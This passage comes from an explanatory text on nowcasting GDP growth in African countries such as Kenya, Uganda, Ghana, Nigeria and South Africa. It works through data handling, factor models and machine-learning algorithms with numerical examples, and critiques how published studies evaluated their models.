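| Exchange rate, weeks 3–4 | 100 | 107 |
| Exchange rate, weeks 5–6 | 101 | 107 |
| Exchange rate, weeks 7–8 | 101 | 106 |
| Exchange rate, weeks 9–10 | 102 | 106 |
| Exchange rate, weeks 11–13 | 104 | 105 |
| **GDP growth (to be nowcast)** | 3 | −5 |

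Two series now provide nine predictors for each quarter, and the model can give each its own weight. This helps if an indicator leads GDP, because its first month may then matter more than its third. Separate monthly predictors also let an economist run a model on April's figures alone, before those for May and June are available.

The simpler alternative is to average each series over the quarter. Vehicle sales growth becomes −3.7 percent in the first quarter and −36.7 percent in the second, and the table has two predictors instead of nine. Averaging hides the recovery in sales by June. But quarterly GDP is a three-month total, so weighting the months equally is often reasonable, and with 35 quarters it may be wise to use fewer predictors. Averages also suit rolling quarters, which are any three consecutive months. Barhoumi and colleagues, for example, nowcast Nigeria's growth for the three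 months to August 2021, a period for which the statistical office publishes no GDP figure.

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn tried both methods for their machine-learning algorithms and reported whichever had the lower error. This makes the algorithms look slightly more accurate than they would be in practice, because someone making a real nowcast has to choose a method before knowing the errors.

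Mixed data sampling, or MIDAS, lies between the two. It keeps the months separate but makes their weights follow a smooth curve:

weight of month h = exp(a·h + b·h²) ÷ Σₖ exp(a·k + b·k²)

Here h counts months back from the end of the quarter, and the sum runs over all the months in the model. With a = −0.5 and b = 0, the three months of a quarter get weights of about 51, 31 and 19 percent, starting with the latest. Because a and b determine the shape of the weights for any number of months, the formula greatly reduces the number of parameters with 12 months but does little with three. Babii and colleagues use a similar idea and add a penalty that can drop all the months of an unhelpful indicator at once.

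### The ragged edge

The most recent rows of the table are only partly full. This is the jagged edge that Giannone, Reichlin and Small described, now usually called the ragged edge. *Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya* lists the lag for each of its series, which makes it possible to work out what an economist would know about April to June on 10 July:

| Series | Lag in days | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
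| Purchasing managers' index | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remittances from Kenyans abroad | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mobile money | 17 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exports and imports of goods | 41 | Yes | No | No |
| Money supply | 45 | Yes | No | No |
| Electricity, visitor arrivals, vehicle production | 48 | Yes | No | No |
| GDP | 99 | Due on 7 October | | |

Actual lags can differ from these typical ones. The team's electricity production series ran to November 2025, while its visitor arrivals series, with the same stated lag, ended in September.

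One way to deal with the ragged edge is to use only the columns that are already full. On 10 July, those would be three months of the purchasing managers' index, two of mobile money and one of exports. The economist has to fit a new model whenever the set of columns changes.

Another way is to forecast the missing months from each series' own past. Suppose electricity production grew by 6 percent in April, and a simple model predicts each month's growth as 2 plus half the previous month's. It fills in 5 percent for May and 4.5 percent for June. This works when growth changes slowly, but in 2020 a forecast from February's figures would have filled in normal values for April, when many lockdowns were in force.

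The Kalman filter fills the gaps within the nowcasting model itself. It starts with an expected value for the economy's underlying growth and corrects it as data arrive. In its simplest form:

new estimate = expected value + K × (observed figure − figure expected beforehand)

K is larger when a series is more reliable. If a figure is missing, the filter makes no correction for it and gives the estimate a wider margin of error. The 2026 Kenyan model uses this method, so it can handle almost any pattern of gaps, including series with short histories.

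Tests of accuracy often leave out the ragged edge, the missing values in the most recent months. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn compare models at the end of the quarter assuming every indicator is complete, so the errors they report do not include mistakes in forecasting the missing months. Buell and colleagues' data for early 2020 had gaps, including Kenya's mobile money and card payments for March, so their nowcast for that quarter had incomplete information on the weeks when the pandemic reached the country.

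### The COVID-19 dummy

Barhoumi and colleagues' COVID-19 dummy, which is one in pandemic quarters and zero otherwise, enters a linear model as

growth = a + b × indicator + c × dummy

where c is the extra effect of the pandemic. Before the pandemic, the dummy is zero in every row, so any value of c fits the data equally well. This is the same problem as having more predictors than quarters. Barhoumi and colleagues point out that the training set must include at least one pandemic quarter for the dummy to vary.

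A dummy could not improve the first nowcasts of the second quarter of 2020, because forecasters in July had no official GDP figure for a lockdown quarter to fit it to.

One pandemic quarter is enough to estimate c, the coefficient on the pandemic dummy, but not reliably. Suppose the indicators imply growth of −1 percent in that quarter and the outcome is −7 percent. OLS sets c to −6, so the model fits that quarter perfectly whatever caused the gap. If the dummy is still one in the next quarter, the model subtracts 6 points again, even if shops have reopened. With more pandemic quarters, c becomes an average effect, but lockdown severity varied a lot between mid-2020 and late 2021.

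### Learning from other countries

None of these methods helps a country without quarterly GDP, because there is nothing to fit a model to. Barhoumi and colleagues suggested pooling data from many countries as future work on this problem. *Panel Nowcasting for Countries Whose Quarterly GDPs are Unavailable* (Akbal, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tries this approach. Akbal and colleagues counted 20 countries, out of the region's 45, that published no quarterly GDP.

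The team assumed that the same relationship between indicators and growth holds everywhere:

growth of country i in quarter t = f(indicators of country i in quarter t) + error

They estimated f from 6,507 observations across 127 economies with quarterly GDP, instead of the 40 or so available for one country, and then applied it to countries without quarterly figures. They used a form of gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

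They collected 117 indicators, including night-time lights, ship traffic and Google searches. Only 22 were available for every economy in every quarter: six commodity prices, two financial indexes and 14 measures of how much people around the world searched for each country on Google. The prices and financial indexes are the same for every country, and the team thought 22 indicators might be too few to capture changes in growth, so they estimated 78 versions of the model with different sets of indicators. Each country's nowcast for a quarter is the average across the versions for which it has data.

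They tried two other ways of handling missing values, but both led to poor predictions on new data. One was to let the decision trees place missing values on whichever side of a split fitted best. This works if the fact that a value is missing is informative, but a landlocked country lacks shipping data for different reasons than a country whose data are late. The other was to estimate every missing value from the remaining indicators, which was slow and added noise. They also treated a quarter as missing if a series lacked data for any month in it, so one cloudy June removes the night-time lights data for the whole second quarter.

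Pooling even let the team use a very short series, an index of airline passenger capacity that begins in 2019. They set it to zero for all earlier years. Its weight depends only on the quarters since then, as a COVID-19 dummy's would, but those quarters cover many countries where air travel fell by different amounts.

To test the method, Akbal and colleagues left one country at a time out of the training data and predicted its growth from the first quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2022. The table shows the RMSE in percentage points for seven of the 15 African countries they tested. The last column is the first error divided by that of a random walk, so a value below one means the pooled model did better.

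| Country left out | RMSE, trained on all economies | RMSE, trained on sub-Saharan Africa only | Ratio to random walk (all economies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 1.80 | 2.04 | 0.37 |
| Kenya | 2.03 | 2.56 | 0.57 |
| Nigeria | 2.22 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| South Africa | 3.33 | 5.21 | 0.38 |
| Tanzania | 5.27 | 4.58 | 5.31 |
| Botswana | 8.95 | 9.53 | 0.58 |
| Seychelles | 11.29 | 5.02 | 0.87 |

The pooled model beat the random walk in 13 of the 15 countries. Tanzania's ratio is so high because its reported growth hardly changes from quarter to quarter, which makes a random walk very accurate. Training on African countries alone lowered the error in seven countries, raised it in seven and left it unchanged in Namibia, though the team thought it tended to help somewhat.

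This test is easier than a real nowcast because the training data included other countries' GDP for the same quarters, which already reflected the pandemic's effect on growth there. When the team trained the model only on data up to the end of 2019 and predicted the following 11 quarters, its RMSE was 9.8 points, slightly worse than a random walk's. Training on African countries alone reduced the RMSE to 7.5 points, about a tenth better than a random walk's.

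For countries without quarterly GDP, the team could check the nowcasts only against annual growth, so they chained the quarterly nowcasts into annual figures. The RMSE was 6.6 percentage points for the model trained on all economies and 6.1 for the African one. These errors were a quarter to a third lower than a random walk's, but too large to tell a normal year from a recession. The nowcasts were also about 1 point too high on average, perhaps because countries that publish quarterly GDP differ from those that don't.

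Pooling data across countries can miss shocks specific to one country. Sierra Leone's economy grew by 14 percent in 2012 and 19 percent in 2013, when new iron ore mines opened, and shrank by 23 percent in 2015 after the Ebola outbreak and a fall in iron ore prices. The model estimated growth of 3 to 4 percent in each of these years. Other countries' data could not show when a particular mine in Sierra Leone would open or close.

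A country's own indicators may reflect such events. Madagascar is also on the team's list of countries without quarterly GDP. In *Nowcasting Madagascar's real GDP using machine learning algorithms*, Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana (2023) trained several algorithms on ten of the country's quarterly indicators.

### Splitting annual GDP into quarters

Annual GDP gives some information about each quarter, because the four quarters must add up to the annual figure. In 1971 Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin published a method that uses this constraint. It estimates the relationship between annual GDP and the annual total of a quarterly indicator, applies that relationship to each quarter, and then spreads any difference between the sum of the quarterly estimates and the published annual figure over the four quarters.

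Suppose annual GDP is 400 billion shillings and cement sales were 20, 25, 30 and 25 thousand tonnes in the four quarters. Using data from past years, an economist estimates that quarterly GDP, in billions of shillings, is 25 plus 2.8 times cement sales in thousands of tonnes.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement sales | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 100 |
| First estimate of GDP | 81 | 95 | 109 | 95 | 380 |
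| Share of the gap | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Final estimate of GDP | 86 | 100 | 114 | 100 | 400 |

Dividing the annual error equally among the quarters is correct if the errors in different quarters are unrelated. Chow and Lin also allowed for errors that persist from one quarter to the next. The shares then change gradually, which avoids a sudden jump each January. For a year whose GDP is not yet known, the economist has only the first estimate, plus any part of the previous error that is likely to persist.

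The method needs a suitable indicator for each country, and countries without quarterly GDP often lack one. Akbal and Giannone use other countries' GDP instead. In 2024, economies without quarterly figures sent over 96 percent of their exports to countries that have them. Their model summarizes growth around the world in a few common series, for the whole world and for regions, income groups and types of economy. The Kalman filter then estimates each country's missing quarters from these series, under the condition that

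annual growth ≈ (Q1 growth + Q2 growth + Q3 growth + Q4 growth) ÷ 4

where each quarter's growth is year-on-year. This is accurate if the quarters are about the same size. Suppose output in the previous year was 100 in each of the first three quarters and 200 in the fourth, when farmers sold their crop. If growth is 2, 2, 2 and 7 percent, the average is 3.25 percent, but annual growth is 4 percent. Akbal and Giannone describe a version that estimates the weights instead of assuming that they are equal.

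To test the model, they hid Kenya's quarterly GDP after 2010 and kept only the annual figures. The estimated quarters closely followed the real ones, although they show this in a chart and don't give a numerical error. The test shows that the model can divide a known annual total into quarters, but it is weaker evidence that the model can estimate quarters before the annual total is published.

They tested that harder case against the IMF's growth projections for 2022 to 2024, in emerging and low-income economies with only annual GDP. The model was about as accurate as the IMF in October of each year and the following April, although IMF economists could also use trade data, surveys and their knowledge of each country. They again show the comparison as a chart. The model's estimates were less stable, changing by 3.2 points on average between October and April for emerging and low-income economies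 in 2018–2023, compared with 1.2 points for the IMF's.

The approach is weaker in sub-Saharan Africa, where worldwide and regional series explain only 43 percent of the variation in growth, compared with 71 percent in Europe. More of the variation in sub-Saharan Africa comes from events within each country.

### Estimates from satellites

Satellite data have the advantage of reflecting conditions inside every country. The simplest estimate uses an elasticity to convert the change in night-time light into GDP growth.

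Without quarterly GDP, however, an economist cannot estimate a country's own quarterly elasticity and has to use one from other countries, such as the quarterly estimate by Beyer, Hu and Yao. Like the pooled model, this assumes that one relationship holds everywhere. That assumption is risky for night-time lights, because the amount of light that goes with a given GDP differs so much between countries.

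Akbal and colleagues reduce this risk by using lights as one input among many. The Kenyan model leaves out satellite images of lights and pollution, as well as search data, because these also reflect social changes that have little to do with output. This was possible because Kenya publishes 11 suitable monthly series. In countries that publish far less, such as Eritrea or South Sudan, a model without satellite data would rely almost entirely on information from abroad.

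## Factor models for countries with few observations

Buell and colleagues had 14 indicators for Uganda but only 22 quarters of GDP growth. OLS would have to estimate 15 numbers (a weight for each indicator plus a constant) from 22 observations and would probably overfit. The team therefore tried a factor model for Uganda, Kenya and Ghana, which summarizes many indicators in one or a few unobserved common series and relates GDP growth to those alone.

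### One series behind many indicators

Imports, bank lending and tax revenue tend to rise together in a good month because all three depend on the general state of the economy. No one can measure that state directly. A factor model treats it as a hidden series, the factor, and describes each indicator as

indicator = slope × factor + noise

A factor model treats each indicator as a shared factor multiplied by that indicator's own slope, plus noise that affects that indicator alone, such as a late ship or a new tax deadline. Much of the noise cancels out when the model combines many indicators. If nine indicators each measure the factor with a typical error of 3 points, and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 1 point (3 divided by the square root of 9). The economist then needs only a few weights to get from the factor to GDP growth, however many indicators there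 are.

A factor summarizes many indicators, so it may give little weight to the best single predictor. Suppose nine of an oil exporter's ten indicators reflect shops and banks in the capital, and the tenth is oil output. The factor will mostly follow the nine. If growth depends mainly on oil, a regression on oil output alone would predict it better than the factor model. More data can make this worse. For example, adding a hundred shipping series would turn the factor into a measure of port traffic. Buell and colleagues cite Giannone, Reichlin and Small for the view that a well-chosen set of indicators does not have to be large.

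### The three-pass regression filter

One partial remedy is to weight each indicator by its relationship to GDP. Buell and colleagues did this with the mixed-frequency three-pass regression filter from a 2016 paper by Hepenstrick and Marcellino. The filter suits samples with about as many indicators as observations.

**Pass 1** regresses each indicator on GDP growth, one at a time, using quarterly data, and keeps the slopes. In this invented example, imports have a slope of 2 and bank credit a slope of 0.5:

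| Quarter | GDP growth | Import growth | Credit growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |

**Pass 2** takes one month at a time and regresses that month's indicator values on the slopes from pass 1. The result is the factor for the month. If imports grew by 4 percent in April and credit by 1 percent, then

factor = Σ(slope × value) ÷ Σ(slope²) = (2 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (2² + 0.5²) = 8.5 ÷ 4.25 = 2

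Both indicators give a factor of 2 here, since 4 ÷ 2 and 1 ÷ 0.5 are both 2. If credit had grown by 3 percent, it would have given a factor of 6, and the estimate from both indicators together would have been 2.2. The estimate stays close to the value from imports because each indicator's weight is proportional to the square of its slope.

The regression in pass 2 has no intercept. Buell and colleagues had only one indicator for some months, and one point cannot determine both a slope and an intercept. When they estimated the intercept, it was usually close to zero. Leaving it out also helps with the ragged edge, because the factor can be calculated from whichever indicators have already appeared.

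**Pass 3** predicts quarterly GDP growth from the factors for the three months of the quarter, which enter as separate predictors, as in skip-sampling:

growth = c + b₁ × factor₁ + b₂ × factor₂ + b₃ × factor₃

With factors of 2, 3 and 4, weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and a constant of zero, the prediction is 3.1 percent. The team then added the previous quarter's residual (the gap between actual and fitted growth) to the regression as a predictor. If last quarter's growth was 0.5 percentage points above the model's estimate and the weight on the residual is 0.4, the prediction rises by 0.2 points to 3.3 percent. They did not use last quarter's growth as a predictor because, in so short a sample, it might be the only one that mattered.

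### Which indicators dominate the factor

The team dropped any indicator whose adjusted R² in pass 1 was below zero. Adjusted R² measures fit after subtracting what a predictor would explain by chance. With a single predictor, it is above zero whenever the slope is larger than its standard error, the typical error in estimating it. This is a weak test that an indicator unrelated to GDP would pass about one time in three.

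A weak indicator that passes can also dominate the factor, because pass 2 does not account for how precisely pass 1 estimated each slope. Ghana's stock index has a slope of 14.0 with a standard error of 13.4. By the formula above, it gets about 85 percent of the weight in any month when all six Ghanaian series are available. The interest rate has the clearest statistical link to Ghana's growth but gets about 3 percent. In Uganda, private-sector credit and deposits together get about 80 percent, while the money supply, which has the clearest link there, gets about 0.1 percent. So the method can give little weight to the best single predictor, even though it uses GDP to set the weights. Dividing each indicator by its standard deviation beforehand would reduce the problem, but the published slopes suggest the team did not do this.

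Some slopes also have the wrong sign. Kenya's factor depends almost entirely on inflation, the number of ships carrying exports and their load. The negative slope on inflation makes sense in a country where drought raises food prices and cuts harvests. But both shipping slopes are also negative, so a fall in export traffic raises the factor. The most likely cause is that two trends happened to coincide in a short sample, as with the euro area PMI.

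### Results for Uganda, Kenya and Ghana

Buell and colleagues compared the filter with an ARMA(1,1), which predicts growth from last quarter's growth and last quarter's prediction error. The errors are in percentage points.

| Country | Indicators | Quarters used to fit the model | Test quarters | RMSE, three-pass filter | RMSE, ARMA(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 14 | 22 | 4 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
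| Kenya | 6 | 14 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Ghana | 6 | 32 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

The filter beat the benchmark only in Kenya, where its errors were also smaller than those of the team's machine-learning models. In Ghana, its error was about three-quarters larger than the benchmark's. Buell and colleagues nevertheless describe the filter as highly accurate in all three countries, considering how little data was available.

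With four to seven test quarters, a single quarter can decide the ranking. In Kenya, one miss of about 1 percentage point would give the benchmark its RMSE of 0.47, even if its other four predictions were perfect. In Uganda, the filter predicted growth of 3.4 percent for the last quarter of 2019 and the benchmark predicted 4.7 percent. Actual growth was 5.4 percent. If the table uses these errors, the filter had the lower RMSE over the first three quarters, about 0.9 against 1.25, and lost its lead in the fourth.

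The team also reports that predictions became more accurate in recent periods, and it finds the narrowing confidence intervals for Uganda and Ghana encouraging. But Uganda's 2-point miss came in the most recent test quarter. Kenya's interval looks too narrow. For the first quarter of 2020, the filter gave 5.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 0.2 points. If a model's typical error is 0.21 points, that interval should contain the outcome only about two-thirds of the time.

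Buell and colleagues argue that the benchmark did well because growth in the three countries had become less volatile and each quarter tended to resemble the one before, which favors a model that relies on persistence. They argue that such a model becomes less useful in a crisis, when past growth is a poor guide. This is reasonable, because an ARMA model cannot respond to a lockdown until GDP figures show its effects, while a factor model can respond as soon as the indicators do.

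Their tests cannot confirm it, however, because every test quarter came before 2020. The factor model must also have learned the right relationships in calm years. Kenya's had not, since the collapse in shipping in spring 2020 would have pushed its factor up. The nowcasts for the first quarter of 2020 offer a little more evidence:

| Country | Three-pass filter | ARMA(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 5.7 | 5.0 |
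| Kenya | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Ghana | 6.0 | 6.5 |

In Uganda and Kenya, the filter predicted faster growth than the benchmark did in the quarter when the pandemic reached the region. This was a hard test because the virus affected only the last weeks of that quarter. But the filter did not give the early warning that would justify choosing it over a more accurate benchmark.

### A daily index for South Africa

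For South Africa, the team built a daily index of economic activity instead of a GDP nowcast. The index followed a US one designed by Aruoba, Diebold and Scotti, and used three series: a daily share price from June 2006, monthly vehicle sales and quarterly GDP. The model assumes that a hidden daily factor drives all three and that each day's factor depends partly on the day before. The Kalman filter treats the days between two figures as missing data, so one model can use all three frequencies.

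Buell and colleagues called the index preliminary because it had few inputs and they had not established a robust link to GDP growth. The share price was too volatile to be the starting point for estimating the model. The ticker they give belongs to the company that runs the Johannesburg exchange, so the series seems to be one company's share price and not a market index. They also entered the data as levels, which mix long-run growth with the business cycle. For the next version they recommended growth rates and more series. They also recommended weekly or monthly data, partly because fitting ten parameters to 3,618 days took about four hours.

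### Central banks' models and activity indices

South Africa has much longer data than Uganda or Ghana, and factor models have a stronger record there. In *Nowcasting Real GDP growth in South Africa* (2016), Kabundi, Nel and Ruch adapted the method of Giannone, Reichlin and Small to 21 series for the South African Reserve Bank. Their model clearly beat a random walk, two autoregressive models and four vector autoregressions, which predict several series from one another's past values. It was about as accurate as the Reuters and Bloomberg consensus forecasts, although those forecasters could use their own judgment. Kabundi and colleagues tested it on the 19 quarters from early 2010 to late 2014, far more than in the three-country test, but that period had no shock like that of 2020.

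The Reserve Bank's researchers later added more models. *Nowcasting South African GDP using a suite of statistical models* (Botha, Reid and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that loads the data, runs on a schedule and posts its nowcasts to an internal blog. The researchers compared the nowcasts with forecasts by market analysts and the bank, and checked how the models performed on different data vintages (the data available on a given date, before later revisions).

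The central banks of Ghana and Uganda also publish composite indices of economic activity. These also combine many series into one, but the usual method needs no GDP data. An early version of Uganda's index combined eight monthly series: exports, imports, credit, three kinds of tax revenue, cement production and the sales of selected products. It followed the Conference Board, an American business research group, in giving volatile series less weight. For example, in an index of only credit and cement production, if credit typically changes by 1 percent a month and cement production by 4 percent, credit gets a weight of 0.8 and cement 0.2. If credit then grows by 1 percent and cement production by 4 percent, the index rises by 1.6 percent.

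A country with very little GDP data can still have an activity index, but the index does not measure growth in the same units as GDP. Uganda's index was 185.6 in February 2026, up 0.6 percent from January, according to The Cooperator's *Three indices point to positive outlook for Ugandan economy* (2026). An economist would have to estimate the index's past relationship with GDP to turn that increase into a nowcast of GDP growth.

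Ghana's figures show how far an index of economic activity can diverge from GDP. The Bank of Ghana's index grew by 11.9 percent in the year to November 2020, when the region's economy shrank, compared with 3.4 percent a year earlier, according to MyJoyOnline's *BoG's economic activity index picks up strongly*. MyJoyOnline put the index's growth at 12.6 percent in March 2026, and allAfrica's *BoG Holds Policy Rate At 14 Percent* gave 13.4 percent for May. Graphic Online's *BoG realigns policy rate to 11% amid inflation risks* (2026) reported 17.7 percent for September, which the bank attributed to private-sector credit, exports, tourist arrivals and construction. Credit to the private sector was growing by 37.2 percent, several times faster than the economy.

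GDP growth was much slower and steadier, at 6.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 percent in the first half, according to Business & Financial Times' *H1 2026 growth holds steady at 6.2%* (2026). That report appeared on 10 September, 72 days after the half-year ended, so Ghana's GDP figures can now come out with a much shorter lag than the 162 days that Akbal and Giannone list.

Ghana's statistical office also publishes a monthly indicator that is closer to GDP. It covers every activity in the quarterly accounts and adjusts for inflation using consumer and producer prices (Ghana Statistical Service, *MIEG Newsletter July 2025*, 2025). Ghanaian Times' *Economy grows 6.8% in August* (2026) reports growth of 7.0 percent in July 2026 and 6.8 percent in August, in line with recent GDP figures. The August figure came out about ten weeks after the month ended, while the central bank announced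 its September index after seven weeks.

The central bank's index comes out sooner, but it would have been a poor guide to the change in GDP growth in early 2026. The index sped up between March and May, while GDP growth slowed from 6.4 percent in the first quarter to 6.0 percent in the second.

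## Machine-learning algorithms trained on about forty quarters

A factor model condenses many indicators into one series and relates that series to GDP. Most machine-learning algorithms relate GDP growth to the indicators directly and limit overfitting in other ways. Buell and colleagues used four of these algorithms for South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria: the elastic net, support vector regression, random forests and gradient boosting. Barhoumi and colleagues tried more than 30 types of model, including these four, and chose boosted trees for Nigeria and a support vector machine for Botswana.

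### Elastic net

The elastic net is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It chooses the weights β that minimize

Σₜ (growthₜ − predictionₜ)² + λ × Σⱼ [α|βⱼ| + (1 − α)βⱼ²]

where t counts quarters and j counts indicators. The first sum is the one that OLS minimizes, so λ = 0 gives OLS, and a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. The other setting, α, decides the type of penalty. With α = 0 the penalty falls on squared weights, which is called ridge regression. With α = 1 it falls on absolute weights, which is called the lasso.

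Suppose a researcher has 40 quarters and two unrelated indicators, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With λ = 10, the weights are:

| Indicator | OLS | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing managers' index | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.375 |
| Share prices | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 |

Ridge multiplies every weight by 40 ÷ (40 + 10), or 0.8, and keeps both indicators. The lasso subtracts 10 ÷ (2 × 40), or 0.125, from the size of each weight and drops any indicator whose weight is smaller than that. The same penalty would have much less effect with 400 quarters, where ridge would multiply the weights by 0.98.

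It also gives an answer where OLS has none, as in the earlier example with three indicators and only two quarters. A very weak penalty picks one of the many sets of weights that fit:

| Method | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Nowcast (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge (α = 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.7 |
| Elastic net (α = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Lasso (α = 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2.0 |

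All three still match both past quarters exactly. Their nowcasts differ by up to 1.3 points only because of α, and two quarters of data are not enough to determine which value of α is right.

The lasso tends to be unstable when indicators move together, because it may keep one and drop the others almost at random. The elastic net handles such groups better, according to *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (Attolico, 2025). This matters for Buell and colleagues' data, in which each monthly series fills three columns that are often similar. All three versions are limited to fitting straight lines, so the researcher has to add predictors to capture any nonlinear relation.

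### Support vector regression

Support vector regression ignores small errors. It sets a band of width ε on either side of the prediction and counts only the part of each error that lies outside the band. In its linear form it minimizes

½ × Σⱼ βⱼ² + C × Σₜ max(0, |errorₜ| − ε)

If ε is 0.5 and the errors in four quarters are 0.3, −0.4, 2 and −6 percentage points, the first two add nothing to the loss, and the others add 1.5 and 5.5. The crash quarter, with the error of −6, accounts for 79 percent of the total, compared with 89 percent if the errors were squared, so one extreme quarter influences the model less than it would influence OLS. The parameter C sets how much these losses matter relative to keeping the weights small.

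Only quarters on the edge of the band or outside it, called support vectors, affect the final weights. With a sample of 40 quarters and a wide band, a handful of quarters may determine the whole model.

To fit curves, the method can add squares and products of the indicators as extra predictors. Kenya's 142 predictors would become 10,295. A kernel avoids this by measuring how similar each pair of quarters is, which for Kenya's 35 quarters means only 595 pairs. The most popular choice is the radial basis function:

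similarity of quarters s and t = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the two quarters' indicators. The similarity is 1 for identical quarters, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at a distance of 3σ. The prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the new quarter's similarities to past quarters. Kenya has so many predictors that most quarters are about equally far apart, so the kernel distinguishes poorly between them.

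### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree sorts quarters into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average growth of the group. This invented oil exporter has eight quarters of data:

| Quarter | PMI | Oil price (dollars) | GDP growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 110 | 7 |
| 2 | 54 | 105 | 7 |
| 3 | 56 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 53 | 55 | 3 |
| 5 | 52 | 65 | 5 |
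| 6 | 48 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 46 | 45 | −1 |
| 8 | 44 | 40 | −2 |

The algorithm tries every possible split on both indicators and keeps the one that reduces the squared errors most. Here it asks whether the PMI is below 50, which cuts the sum of squared errors from 87 to 15. It then splits the quarters with a higher PMI by whether oil costs less than 85 dollars, which cuts the sum to 4. The finished tree has three predictions:

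- PMI below 50: −1 percent (quarters 6, 7 and 8)
- PMI of 50 or more and oil below 85 dollars: 4 percent (quarters 3, 4 and 5)
- PMI of 50 or more and oil at 85 dollars or more: 7 percent (quarters 1 and 2)

The tree includes an interaction, because the oil price affects the prediction only when the PMI is high. With more questions, the tree could put every quarter in its own group and fit the sample perfectly, which would be overfitting.

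A random forest deals with this by growing hundreds of trees and averaging their predictions. Each tree uses a different random sample of the quarters, drawn with replacement, so some quarters appear more than once and others not at all. The algorithm also chooses each split from a random subset of the indicators. The trees therefore make different errors, and much of the error cancels out in the average.

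A random forest needs little data preparation, but 40 quarters limit what it can represent. If each group must contain at least three quarters, a tree has at most 13 groups, so it represents a slow rise in growth as a few steps. A rare event also has little influence, because about 36 percent of the trees leave out any given quarter.

### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it grows them one after another. Each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier trees left:

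new prediction = old prediction + η × (tree fitted to the remaining errors)

The learning rate, η, is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how much any one tree can change the prediction. With η = 0.5 and one split per tree, boosting on the eight quarters starts from their average growth of 2.9 percent. The first tree splits the quarters at a PMI of 50, and the second splits the remaining errors at an oil price of about 103 dollars.

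| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prediction | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| After the first tree | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| After the second tree | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Actual growth | 7 | −2 |

Further trees would bring both predictions closer to the actual figures, but later trees increasingly fit chance features of the sample. XGBoost, the version of boosting that Buell and colleagues used, adds a penalty that limits this overfitting. Attolico warns in a review that without strict limits on the trees, both boosting and random forests can overfit rare episodes and do worse in a shock.

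### Hyperparameters

The settings that a researcher fixes before fitting a model are called hyperparameters.

| Method | Hyperparameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | λ | Smaller weights |
| | α | More indicators dropped |
| Support vector regression | C | Closer fit to quarters outside the band |
| | ε | Wider band, so fewer quarters count |
| | σ (radial kernel) | Smoother curve, with more influence for dissimilar quarters |
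| Random forest | Number of trees | More stable average |
| | Smallest group size | Fewer groups in each tree |
| | Indicators tried at each split | Trees that resemble one another more |
| Gradient boosting | Number of trees | Closer fit, and eventually overfitting |
| | Learning rate η | Faster fit, with larger steps |
| | Depth of each tree | More indicators combined in one tree |

Researchers usually choose these values by cross-validation, which is unreliable in a short sample. A search over 100 values of α and ten of λ compares 1,000 elastic nets, and with 35 quarters some will do well by luck. Values that work on other data may not work here either. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) uses boosted trees up to ten questions deep on monthly British data from 1998. A tree that deep could put each of 40 quarters in its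 own group.

Buell and colleagues note that linear models generally need less data than nonlinear ones. They cite a 2019 working paper on South African GDP by Lisa-Cheree Martin in which, with 15 predictors, an elastic net had lower error than random forests, support vector machines and recurrent neural networks.

### Predicting a fall deeper than any on record

Suppose a pandemic now hits the oil exporter, and the PMI drops to 37 and the oil price to 30 dollars. Both are lower than in any of the eight past quarters.

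| Model fitted to the eight quarters | Nowcast (percent) |
|---|---|
| Single tree | −1 |
| Random forest | −2 at the lowest |
| Two boosted trees, as above | 0.4 |
| Linear regression on the PMI | −7.2 |

The single tree puts the new quarter in the group with a PMI below 50, and the prediction would be the same if the PMI were 10. A forest has the same limit, because its prediction is a weighted average of past growth rates:

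prediction = Σₜ wₜ × growthₜ, where every wₜ is zero or more and the weights add up to 1

Boosted trees group the new quarter with quarter 8 at every split, because quarter 8 had the lowest PMI and the lowest oil price. More trees would move the nowcast toward quarter 8's growth of −2 percent, but not below it, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it.

Boosted trees can go somewhat further than forests because they add effects together, although Goulet Coulombe and colleagues treat the two as having exactly the same limit. Suppose growth is 4 percent in normal quarters, −2 percent when only the PMI is low and −2 percent when only oil is cheap. Boosted trees that each split on one indicator would subtract 6 points for each problem and predict −8 percent if both occurred at once. The prediction would not fall below that, however bad the indicators became.

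The linear regression has no lower limit on its predictions. It applies the same slope, 0.72 points of growth per PMI point, to any reading, which can also produce large errors. At a PMI of 18, the reported figure for South Africa in April 2020, it predicts that the economy will shrink by 21 percent.

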